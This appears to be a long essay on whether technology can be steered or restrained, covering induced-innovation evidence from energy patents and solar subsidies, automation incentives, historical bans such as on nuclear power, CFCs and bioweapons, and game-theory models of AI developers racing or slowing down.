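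The effect of a fuel tax also depends on whether the cleaner technology can replace the one that burns the fuel. Electric cars do the same job as petrol cars, so taxing petrol enlarges the market for electric cars. But if wind farms need gas plants for calm days, taxing gas could make wind power less attractive too.

### How a temporary subsidy can change the winner

Inventors build on earlier work in their field, so an early lead can grow. In an example with invented numbers, research fields A and B serve the same purpose, and A starts with a quality of 150 and B with 100. All researchers work in the field where they earn more, which is the higher-quality field if there is no subsidy. The field they choose improves by 10% a year, and the other stays as it is.

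| Year | A, no subsidy | B, no subsidy | A, if B is subsidized for five years | B, if B is subsidized for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 5 | 242 | 100 | 150 | 161 |
| 10 | 389 | 100 | 150 | 259 |
| 20 | 1,009 | 100 | 150 | 673 |

At first the government has to raise earnings in B by a little over 50%, but by the fifth year raising them by 3% is enough. After that B is ahead, and researchers stay there without a subsidy. If the government stopped after four years, B would have reached only 146 and everyone would return to A.

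The change leaves the best technology in year 20 a third worse than it would otherwise have been, or about four years behind. If another country had continued with A, its firms would be four years ahead, and competition might undo the change. The example assumes that B can improve as far as A. If B could never get beyond 200, patient investors would eventually go back to A.

### Energy prices and patents

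*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), by the economist David Popp, uses American patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether energy prices affect which technologies people invent. Popp measured each energy technology's share of all patent applications so that general changes in patenting wouldn't distort the result. He also used citations between patents to estimate how much useful knowledge was available to inventors in each field.

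Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, reports a long-run elasticity of 0.354 for 11 technologies, which means that if energy prices double, a technology's share of patents eventually rises by about 28%. More than half of that rise comes within five years. Solar patents rose far more, from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975. The elasticity can't explain this increase, because even a tenfold rise in prices would only slightly more than double a technology's share. Inventors may have expected prices to keep rising, and the government was also spending more on energy research.

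In most of these fields, patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices rose until 1981. Popp attributes the early decline to diminishing returns. Later energy patents were less likely to be cited, which suggests they gave other inventors less to build on. An incentive may therefore have to grow to sustain the same amount of research.

The wording of a rule can matter as much as its strictness. Before 1990, American law required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur from their smoke. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run, but had no reason to make them remove more than 90%. A 1990 law instead limited total emissions and let companies trade permits to pollute. Popp found that inventors then patented fewer scrubber designs, but the new designs removed more sulphur. In 1995 alone, companies installed 11 scrubbers that removed at least 95%. A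 rule that requires AI developers to pass a fixed safety test could similarly encourage them mainly to find cheaper ways to pass it.

Everyone in Popp's study faced the same national energy price, so it is hard to separate the effect of that price from other events in the same years that might also have affected inventors. To address this, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, calculated a separate fuel price for each firm in the car industry. They averaged prices across countries, giving more weight to those where the firm had patented before the study period, since it probably sold most of its cars there. If a tax raises fuel prices by 20% in one country only, the price rises by about 16% for a firm with 80% of its weight there and by about 4% for a firm with 20%. If fuel prices affect research, the first firm should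 change its research more.

Higher fuel prices shifted research away from combustion engines and toward electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars. In the main estimates, a 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more patents for these cars and about 6% fewer for combustion engines. *Green Innovation* (Hémous 2024), a lecture by one of the researchers, divides the combustion-engine patents further. Patents that did nothing to save fuel fell by about 8%, while patents for more efficient combustion engines showed no clear change.

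Aghion and colleagues also found the path dependence the theory predicts. Firms with many clean or dirty patents went on to produce more of the same kind, and they learned from other inventors around them. A carmaker's past dirty research therefore weakens the effect of a new incentive until the firm has built up enough clean research.

Some of this persistence comes from inventors. *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) found that when the price of natural gas rises, most of the additional clean patents come from people who already worked on clean energy, and newcomers respond less. The short-run effect of a subsidy is therefore limited if few people know the subject.

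Patents measure research activity better than they measure useful technology, and many are commercially worthless. Still, together these studies are good evidence that people can shift research by changing prices, but they don't show that the favoured technology will outcompete the alternatives.

### What public purchasing did for solar power

Solar power is the best-known example of a favoured technology that became competitive. In the mid-1970s a solar panel cost about $100 per watt in today's money, which hardly anyone but satellite operators could afford. Japan began subsidizing rooftop panels in 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed sellers of solar electricity a high price for twenty years, and Chinese manufacturers later built enormous factories to meet the demand. By 2019 panels cost less than 40 cents per watt.

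Falling costs also make people buy more solar panels, so the link between sales and costs doesn't prove that subsidies lowered the cost. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik examined the causes more directly in 2018 by separating the factors that determine a panel's cost, such as the amount of silicon, its price and the size of the factory. Costs fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012, and the researchers attributed roughly 60% of this decline to policies that enlarged the market. Larger factories mattered most after 2001, while research had mattered more before then.

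Drago's *Technocalvinism* uses renewable energy to argue that people can steer technology. Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, coined the title to compare technological determinism with Calvin's doctrine of predestination. He points out that governments and investors supported renewables for years before the technology could compete on price. Renewables provided about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, much of it from dams, not close to half as he claims, but solar costs have fallen.

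Solar is also an example chosen because it succeeded. Several governments spent tens of billions of dollars on fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, without making them competitive. Public money helped solar because engineers could keep making panels cheaper, which nobody could be sure of at the start.

### Replacing workers or helping them

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson apply the theory to automation in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that since about 1980 American companies have put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into making them more productive, and that tax, law and corporate aims all encourage this. Some of the resulting machines are hardly an improvement. A self-checkout, for example, saves the shop wages because customers do the cashier's work, but scanning the goods takes as much effort as before.

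Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, but equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose a worker costs $40,000 before tax and a machine that does the same work costs $45,000. If labour is taxed at 30% and machines at 5%, the company pays $52,000 for the worker or $47,250 for the machine, so it buys the machine even though the worker would be cheaper without taxes.

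Equal taxes wouldn't protect that job for long. At these rates, the difference in tax makes the machine cheaper than the worker only while the machine's pre-tax cost is between 100% and 124% of the worker's. If the machine's cost halves every two years, it passes through this range in about seven months.

Taxes could do more by changing what people invent. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and colleagues tested this with the car study's method, replacing fuel prices with wages. They found that a 1% rise in low-skilled workers' wages led to 2% to 5% more inventions in automated machinery. This is the most direct evidence for Acemoglu and Johnson's argument, although it concerns factory machines instead of language models.

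The evidence on law and corporate aims is less direct. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that American labour law has left unions too weak to influence how companies use new technology, and that managers have learned to treat workers mainly as a cost. A study by Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire found that firms in the United States and Denmark paid lower wages after appointing managers with business degrees, without becoming more productive. This supports the claim about managers' attitudes but isn't evidence of which technologies they chose. Acemoglu and Johnson also blame AI researchers, who since Alan Turing have tended to judge a machine by whether it can match a person rather than by how much it helps people.

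Acemoglu and Johnson want to change the incentives within a market economy, for example through more equal taxes and subsidies for technology that helps workers. O'Neill and colleagues also prefer AI tools to AI that acts by itself, but they consider the pursuit of economic growth the underlying problem. They would treat AI as a commons and cap the resources it uses, because people tend to consume more when efficiency improves. Their proposal would require a much larger political change, and the studies of fuel prices provide little evidence about whether it would work.

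Even if governments can steer technology, they might do better to let it develop and share the gains. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz conclude that steering is more valuable when redistribution works badly. For example, suppose invention X gives owners $12 billion and costs workers $2 billion, while invention Y gives owners $2 billion and workers $4 billion. X creates more wealth in total, but to leave workers as well off as they would be with Y, the government must get $6 billion to them. If nothing is lost in the transfer, owners keep $6 billion, so X is better. If half of what the government collects is lost, it must take $12 billion and owners keep nothing, so Y is better. When 40% is lost, owners end up with $2 billion either way, so the two are equal.

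Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering technology becomes more valuable as machines begin to reduce the value of labour, but less valuable once labour is worth very little. Governments should then rely more on redistribution, because no realistic choice of technology would restore wages. On this account, steering towards tools for workers makes most sense during the transition.

### What AI researchers study

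AI research might narrow as in the example of fields A and B, with most people joining the leading field because it leads. Klinger and colleagues looked for this in papers posted up to August 2020. They used software to sort the papers by topic, then measured how evenly researchers spread their work across topics and how different the topics were. Variety rose sharply after 2012, as people tried deep learning on new problems. By most of their measures, it stopped growing in 2017 and may then have begun to fall.

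Companies took part in AI research about ten times as often as in the other subjects on the server. Company papers covered a narrower range of topics, and their smaller number doesn't fully explain this, since the difference also appeared in random samples of equal size. They concentrated on areas such as advertising, recommendations and faster computing, and covered health and ethics less. They also received about twice as many citations as other papers, even after Klinger and colleagues allowed for topic, year and the number of institutions involved.

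MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley had some of the least varied interests for their size, as did Google and Microsoft. These universities worked closely with companies, which may have influenced them or chosen them because they already shared the companies' interests. Klinger and colleagues don't establish the cause, and they acknowledge that some of the lost variety may have been work on outdated methods.

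The previous study's data end more than two years before ChatGPT. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. But they measured who builds the models, not how varied the research is, and a field with many more companies could still explore fewer ideas.

Klinger and colleagues see three problems for governments that want more variety. Governments also want quick economic results, and talk of a global race strengthens that motive. They know less than researchers about which neglected ideas are promising. Their research budgets are much smaller than those of the large technology companies, so grants would probably need support from regulation, such as penalties for harm that AI systems cause.

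### Protection before danger

Differential technological development, Bostrom's term for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, applies the same tools to safety. The protection can be a feature that makes the dangerous technology safer, a separate defence such as a vaccine, or a less harmful substitute, as solar power is for coal. Drago argues that the order of development is often open, because building a stronger defence doesn't require building a stronger weapon first.

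Suppose a dangerous system takes 400 years of one researcher's work to build, and the defence against it takes 300. With 100 people working on the system and 50 on the defence, the system arrives after four years and the defence after six. If 25 people move from the system to the defence, the defence arrives after four years and the system after five years and four months. People then have protection in time, without a ban or any reduction in total research. Doubling the original number of researchers in both fields wouldn't have changed the order.

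Moving researchers from a dangerous field to a protective one only works if advances in the second don't also advance the first. A program that finds security flaws can help companies repair them, but also help criminals exploit them. Researchers developed methods for training language models on human feedback partly to make AI safer, and the same methods helped turn ChatGPT into a successful product. Moving people to a protective field may therefore speed up the dangerous one. Even if the fields are separate, somebody has to judge correctly which technology is dangerous and which is protective before either exists.

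### Would replacement win anyway?

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize expect machines that fully replace workers to eventually outcompete tools, which they think can improve only so far. Subsidies could keep tools ahead for a time, but they would have to continue forever, and any country that stopped paying them would gain an advantage.

Drago replies that there may be competitive alternatives. He argues that people threatened with replacement will pay for tools that keep them employable, a demand he calls a "countermarket". He also thinks skilled researchers have unusual influence because companies compete hard for them. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars and was turned down. Both forces could fade. People can pay for tools only while they earn money, which Drago recognizes when he urges developers to act now. Researchers will lose influence if AI takes over more of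 their work.

AI is also harder to steer than energy because competing uses of AI can share the same underlying technology. A better battery does little for a petrol engine, but an AI that assists workers and one that replaces them can use the same language model. A subsidy for AI that assists workers could therefore pay for much of the research that makes replacing them possible.

Who is right depends on whether people still contribute anything once a machine can do a job alone. In chess they did for a while. Around 2005, teams of people and computers beat computers playing alone in tournaments, but programs have since become so strong that a human partner is little or no help. A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to gain when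 the person was better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. This favours Mechanize's view, but the experiments mostly measured short tasks with a clear answer, and used older AI. In many jobs people also decide what is worth doing or take responsibility for the result, and customers may simply want a human.

More useful evidence would come from following the same jobs over several years as AI improves. If teams kept their advantage over AI alone even after AI could do every part of the work, tools would have a lasting market. If the advantage disappeared in one occupation after another, tools would look like a stage on the way to replacement. Governments could also observe what companies do when support for assistive AI ends. Path dependence predicts that many would continue with it, while Mechanize's argument implies that they would soon switch to AI that replaces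 workers.

Incentives can successfully promote one technology without preventing the use of another. Subsidies helped make solar panels one of the cheapest sources of electricity, yet the world burned more coal in 2024 than in any earlier year, because demand for energy kept growing and few governments stopped people from burning coal. Similarly, good tools for workers would give employers an alternative to replacing workers, but wouldn't stop any employer from replacing them.

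## Technologies that societies slowed, banned or gave up

To find out whether societies can refuse a useful technology, we have to look at cases in which they tried.

The research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly affect others. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace (2022) lists about ten fields in which concern about safety or ethics seems to have slowed valuable work. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, against economic forces "feebler than commonly thought". Her list consists of educated guesses, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that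 deliberately infect volunteers.

| Technology | Advantage forgone | Who decided | How long | What ended or weakened the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Cleaner and perhaps cheaper electricity | Regulators, under public pressure | Almost no new reactors begun since 1978 | Two reactors in Georgia, finished in 2023 and 2024; demand from data centres |
| Nuclear power, Germany | €3 to €8 billion a year | The government, after the 2011 Fukushima accident | Last reactors closed in 2023 | Nothing so far |
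| Human cloning | Small, since few people want it | Governments, after the cloning of Dolly the sheep | Since the late 1990s | Nothing so far |
| Heritable gene editing | Children without certain inherited diseases | Scientists and governments | Stricter since 2018, though many bans are older | Start-ups began to raise money for it in 2025 |
| Supersonic passenger flight | About half the flying time | The US Congress and aviation regulator, later the airlines | US ban over land from 1973 | A presidential order of June 2025 to repeal the ban |
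| Ozone-depleting chemicals (CFCs) | Cheap, non-flammable coolants and propellants | Governments, in the 1987 Montreal Protocol | Production ended in rich countries by 1996, elsewhere by 2010 | Illegal production in eastern China in the 2010s, which then fell sharply |
| Recombinant DNA | Some months of research | The scientists themselves | July 1974 to February 1975 | Safety rules replaced it |
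| Biological weapons | A cheap way to kill many people | The United States in 1969, then a treaty in force from 1975 | Still in force | A secret Soviet programme, admitted in 1992 |
| Nuclear weapons | Deterrence and prestige | Individual states, often under pressure from allies | Treaty in force since 1970 | Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea built them anyway |

### What nuclear power would have been worth

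In the United States, protesters blocked individual reactors from the early 1960s but never won a national ban. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) attributes nuclear power's decline mainly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Utilities also cancelled many orders in the 1970s because electricity demand grew more slowly than they expected and borrowing became expensive.

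AI Impacts estimates the loss by supposing that a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear plants instead of coal. If better rules made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, Americans would save $16 billion and about 20,000 fewer people would die from air pollution each year. If nuclear plants replaced natural gas instead, Americans would save almost nothing directly, and about 2,000 fewer people would die each year. American utilities have since replaced much of their coal with gas, so the lower figures are now more realistic.

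Germany gave up nuclear power more deliberately. Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the country's reactors in 2010, but reversed its policy within months of Fukushima. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly data from power plants to study the closure of more than half of German nuclear capacity. It finds that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output, at a cost to society of €3 to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 draft put the cost at about $12 billion.

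Even €8 billion is only about 0.2% of Germany's annual output. The country could pay that for decades without falling noticeably behind its neighbours. France had the same technology and was in the same European market, but continued to get about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Belgium also decided on a phase-out, but repealed it in 2025. Governments thus had a real choice about nuclear power.

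### Testing the substitutes rule

Barnett and colleagues proposed that restraint works only if a technology has good substitutes or its advantage comes slowly, and several cases fit this rule. The jumbo jet was a substitute for Concorde and carried about four times as many people across the Atlantic on a similar amount of fuel. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease don't need gene editing because they can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, had tried to protect them from HIV, which doctors could already prevent by other means. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks bans on human cloning have succeeded simply because hardly anyone wants to clone a human being.

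CFCs fit the substitutes rule less well, because the substitutes came partly from the threat of regulation. When scientists first warned in 1974 that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer, no replacement was ready for many uses. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for alternatives, stopped around 1980 when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986 when it seemed likely again. Within a few years, manufacturers had replacements for most uses. A government that accepted the rule in 1980 might have concluded that a ban was hopeless, even though the prospect of a ban made companies look for substitutes.

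Medical research contradicts the rule more directly. Testing covid vaccines by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers might have brought them into use more than a month sooner. That advantage would have come quickly, and AI Impacts values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion, yet no company ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Grace reports that from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

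These restraints held partly because the decision-makers had little to gain from abandoning them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that a regulator gets blamed for approving something harmful but gets little credit for approving something useful. A vaccine company that released its vaccine a month early would have risked its reputation and couldn't have charged for most of the lives it saved. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

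The size of an advantage therefore matters less than who receives it. Restraint is easier when the gains are spread across society and harder when one company or country can keep them, especially at a rival's expense. This revised rule fits both the vaccine trials and nuclear power. It also suggests that AI will be harder to restrain, because AI developers expect to capture much of the value themselves.

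### Weapons and the single violator

Nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, even though under the substitutes rule they should be the hardest technology to restrain. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

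Many of these states probably did have a substitute. West Germany, Japan and South Korea relied on American protection, and the United States and the Soviet Union probably had little need of germ weapons because they had nuclear ones. But counting an alliance as a substitute extends the term beyond another machine, and if any reason for not wanting a technology counts, no case could disprove the rule.

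A stronger reply is that nuclear weapons exist at all. Non-proliferation limited how many countries have them, but nobody prevented the first one from being built. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The United States would have kept its own bombs until inspections were working, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have learned from this period, describes the period as a brief window in which radical proposals became politically possible, although most failed.

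The treaty against biological weapons had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The treaty reduced the number of countries with such weapons, but it didn't stop a superpower that was determined to have them.

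Sandberg compares about a dozen bans and finds that none prevented every violation. The harm a violation does depends on the technology. Factories in eastern China released enough illegal CFCs for atmospheric scientists to notice, but this only slowed the recovery of the ozone layer. AI Impacts notes that most past technologies carried risks that grew with the number of machines, while a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a ban on such systems would fail even if it worked as well as the one on nuclear proliferation.

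### Failures as proof, successes as delay

Human cloning has been possible in principle for about a generation, and nobody is known to have done it. Barnett and colleagues think it is too early to conclude much from this, which is reasonable for a technology whose benefits would come so slowly. But the theory becomes impossible to refute if the same argument is applied to every technology, because its defenders can count whatever gets built as confirmation and call the rest delayed.

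A prediction can be tested only if it includes a date. A prediction made in 1997 that at least one country would permit reproductive cloning by 2025 would have been wrong. The presidential order on supersonic flight came 52 years after the American ban. Calling that a mere delay requires specifying how long the ban would have had to last to count as a success.

People who believe in restraint can make the opposite mistake of treating every abandoned project as a moral choice. Concorde stopped flying after 27 years mainly because it was expensive to run, though noise rules contributed. American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early twentieth century mostly because batteries were heavy and petrol cars could go much farther, although Maas suggests it was because petrol cars seemed more masculine. Such cases show that usefulness limits technology, which no determinist denies.

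### Decisions that leave no record

Maas argues that we underestimate how often people have refused a technology, because refusals are harder to study than weapons that killed people or treaties that failed. A proposal that a committee quickly rejected may leave no record, and even if a record survives, the project may look as though it would never have worked. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) describes a similar problem in research on AI, where decisions about whether to build a system at all are hard to observe.

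This bias could be large. Suppose people considered 100 technologies, built 50 and refused 50, and historians know of 90% of the ones built but only 20% of the ones refused. Historians would then count 45 built and 10 refused, and would conclude that people refuse about 18% of technologies instead of half.

Collections of refusals have the opposite bias, because their compilers were looking for refusals. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need analysis. These cases can show that restraint is possible and suggest which conditions help, but estimating how likely restraint is would require a matching count of tempting and dangerous technologies that people went on to build.

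### How advanced AI compares

Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide on a ban and enforce it. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. The table compares AI with the earlier cases on these conditions and on whether people agreed about the harm.

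| Feature | Where restraint held | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of advantage | Usually small for a whole country | Possibly larger than in any earlier case |
| Actors able to build it | A few states or chemical companies | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| Visibility of the work | Reactors and enrichment plants are hard to hide | Large data centres are visible, but their purpose isn't |
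| Cost of entry | High for nuclear weapons, and it stayed high | Very high for the best models, but falling for any given capability |
| Agreement on the harm | Strong for CFCs and germ weapons | Weak |

**Advantage.** *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), who later co-founded Mechanize, points out that hardly any past technology could have raised output tenfold, so there are few precedents for regulating one that could. The earlier cases are therefore weak evidence about AI in either direction. Germany's willingness to give up 0.2% of its output doesn't show that it would give up half, and nobody has tested whether governments would refuse a very large gain if they thought it might kill their citizens. AI also earns money at every stage of development, whereas an unfinished atomic bomb earns nothing. Maas lists the lack of profitable intermediate uses among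 the features that made earlier projects easier to abandon.

**Actors.** The concentration of AI hardware makes AI look more like the cases in which restraint held. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips and that relatively few large data centres hold most of these chips, measured by performance. CFC production was similarly concentrated, with DuPont alone making about a quarter of the world's supply. But the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing, and Barnett considers widespread distribution of chips difficult to reverse.

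**Visibility.** Inspectors can recognize a half-built reactor, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine, as AI Impacts observes. Finished models are even harder to control. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but running it takes only a few, and the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Although international inspectors could check that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear bombs, nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted, according to Peter Barnett.

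Physics determines roughly how much enriched uranium a simple bomb needs, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Peter Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually. If research continued at the slower rate, a dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only ten of the same chips in a little over eight years. At the faster rate, this would happen in a little over two. A ban on large training runs would therefore become useless unless governments also restricted research into better methods, which is much harder to observe.

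In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Nobody has a comparable measurement of the danger from AI, and Jedlička notes that leading researchers disagree, with views ranging from very optimistic to very pessimistic. He argues that people's response to AI will depend as much on how they interpret it as on what it does. He also cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares an invention to an open door that people have to decide to walk through.

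How much developers expect to gain from a technology also depends on how harmful they think it is. Grace argues that if an AI system would probably destroy its makers too, they have no more reason to build it than to build a useless machine. Only people who think the system will be safe enough, or that somebody else will suffer the damage, have an incentive to race. A convincing demonstration of danger could therefore remove much of the competitive pressure without a treaty, though it might come too late or persuade only the more careful developers.

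### How long a delay has to last

The 1974 moratorium on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms was the shortest restraint in the table and among the most successful. Biologists led by Paul Berg called for it in July because a modified bacterium might spread disease. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions under which most of the work could resume. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes the moratorium as voluntary and universally observed. Seven months were enough because the biologists wanted time to write safety rules, not to prevent genetic engineering, and because a few specialists could write them.

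A delay counts as steering if it changes something that lasts after it ends, such as how people use the technology, who controls it or how well they can protect themselves. In the earlier example, a dangerous system arrives after four years and a defence against it after six. Pausing the system for two years would close that gap if work on the defence continued. A one-year pause would halve the gap, and a ten-year pause would do no more for that defence than a two-year one. Grace criticizes treating any delay that can't last forever as worthless.

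For AI, nobody knows how much time would be needed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a long moratorium that would end only once people had justified confidence that advanced AI wouldn't cause a catastrophe. In the meantime, they could work on safety, adapt to existing systems and keep using narrow AI in fields such as medicine. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation might delay the economic effects of AI but see no compelling reason to expect it to hold growth at historical rates for several decades. These positions are compatible, since a delay far too short to preserve the old economy could still be long enough to solve a particular safety problem.

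Progress can also build up during a pause. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for three years, while algorithms become three times as efficient every year and the price of computing power halves every two years. When the ban ends, the same money buys about 76 times as much effective computing power as it did at the start. In practice, algorithms would probably improve more slowly, because researchers couldn't test them at full scale. Even so, developers might make up much of the lost time in a sudden jump. If the danger of a singularity is that change becomes too fast for people to follow, a pause that ends this way could postpone the danger and make it worse. Governments would then also have to limit the speed of development after the pause.

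## Can competing AI developers slow down together?

Any limit on the speed of AI development would require companies, and eventually countries, to hold back while still competing. A developer that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals, but if all developers slow down together, their relative positions stay much the same and everyone gains time. Whether they can do this depends on what each would gain by speeding up while the others hold back, and on what each expects the others to do.

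### Two games

Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or race. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of each outcome to the developer making the choice.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 in one game, 3 in the other | 2 |

In both games, the developers would rather slow down together than race together. The games differ only in what a developer gets by racing while its rival slows down.

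If a developer gets 5 by racing alone, racing is always its better choice. It gets 5 instead of 4 when its rival slows down, and 2 instead of 0 when its rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 2, although each could have had 4 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

If racing alone is worth 3, each developer does best by doing whatever its rival does. If the rival slows with probability p, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so slowing is better when p is above two thirds. This is an *assurance game*, in which a developer will slow down without any reward or threat if it is confident enough that the other will too.

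The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will slow down. Suppose a single racer is enough to spoil the slowdown, and each rival slows with an independent probability of 90%. The chance that all of them slow is then 73% with three rivals but 66% with four, just below the threshold.

Governments can change the payoffs by fining every developer that races. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of more than 2 makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does, and a fine of 1.5 makes it better for any developer that thinks its rival is more likely than not to slow. Fear of a catastrophe can have a similar effect, as Grace's argument about self-destructive machines suggests. A developer that values winning alone at 5, but thinks a hurried system has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe worth 0, should value racing alone at only 3.

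Developers also face the same rivals month after month, so each can slow down on the understanding that it will race again if the other cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that cheats gains 1 each month until its rival finds out, then loses 2 each month afterward, because both then race. If each month counts 90% as much as the one before, cheating leaves the developer worse off if the rival discovers it within ten months. If each month counts only 70% as much, the rival has to discover it within three. Developers who expect the race to end soon give less weight to later months, so faster progress in AI requires faster inspection. If the winner takes everything, there may be no later months in which to punish cheating.

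### The number of rivals and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race in which developers choose how careful to be. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so every precaution makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI is safe with probability s; otherwise it causes a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e, the *enmity*, measures how much teams mind losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

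Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore undercut the leader if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

Competition limits the leader's safety level to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, it can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

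The following risks of disaster come from solving the model with μ = 2, so that differences in skill can count for up to twice as much as differences in safety.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

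More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely, as one would expect. Armstrong and his colleagues were more surprised that disaster also becomes more likely when teams know where they stand in the race. A team that knows it is just behind can see exactly how much caution to give up to get ahead, while a team that doesn't know its position would be giving up safety for only a somewhat better chance of winning.

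These patterns have exceptions. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability but 42% if everyone knows everything. When enmity is very low and capabilities are private, a third team can slightly reduce the risk, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and so can be more cautious.

The lead in AI has recently changed hands about every seven weeks, which suggests that the leader's advantage, Δ, is small, and public test scores let everyone see the gap. But the model examines only what teams know about capability. Its teams can't see one another's safety levels or make promises about their own. An inspector who confirmed that a rival was taking precautions would provide the information about safety that players in an assurance game need.

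### When belief causes the race

Telling developers that a race is inevitable can start one in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where they would race anyway. Suppose two developers both slow down because each is 80% confident that the other will. If a widely read essay reduces their confidence to 60%, and that is too low for either to risk slowing down, both will race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that the essay was right.

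Jedlička compares reactions to AI with the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fisher and Severini conclude that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They hope that admitting how uncertain such predictions are will give governments and companies more room to choose.

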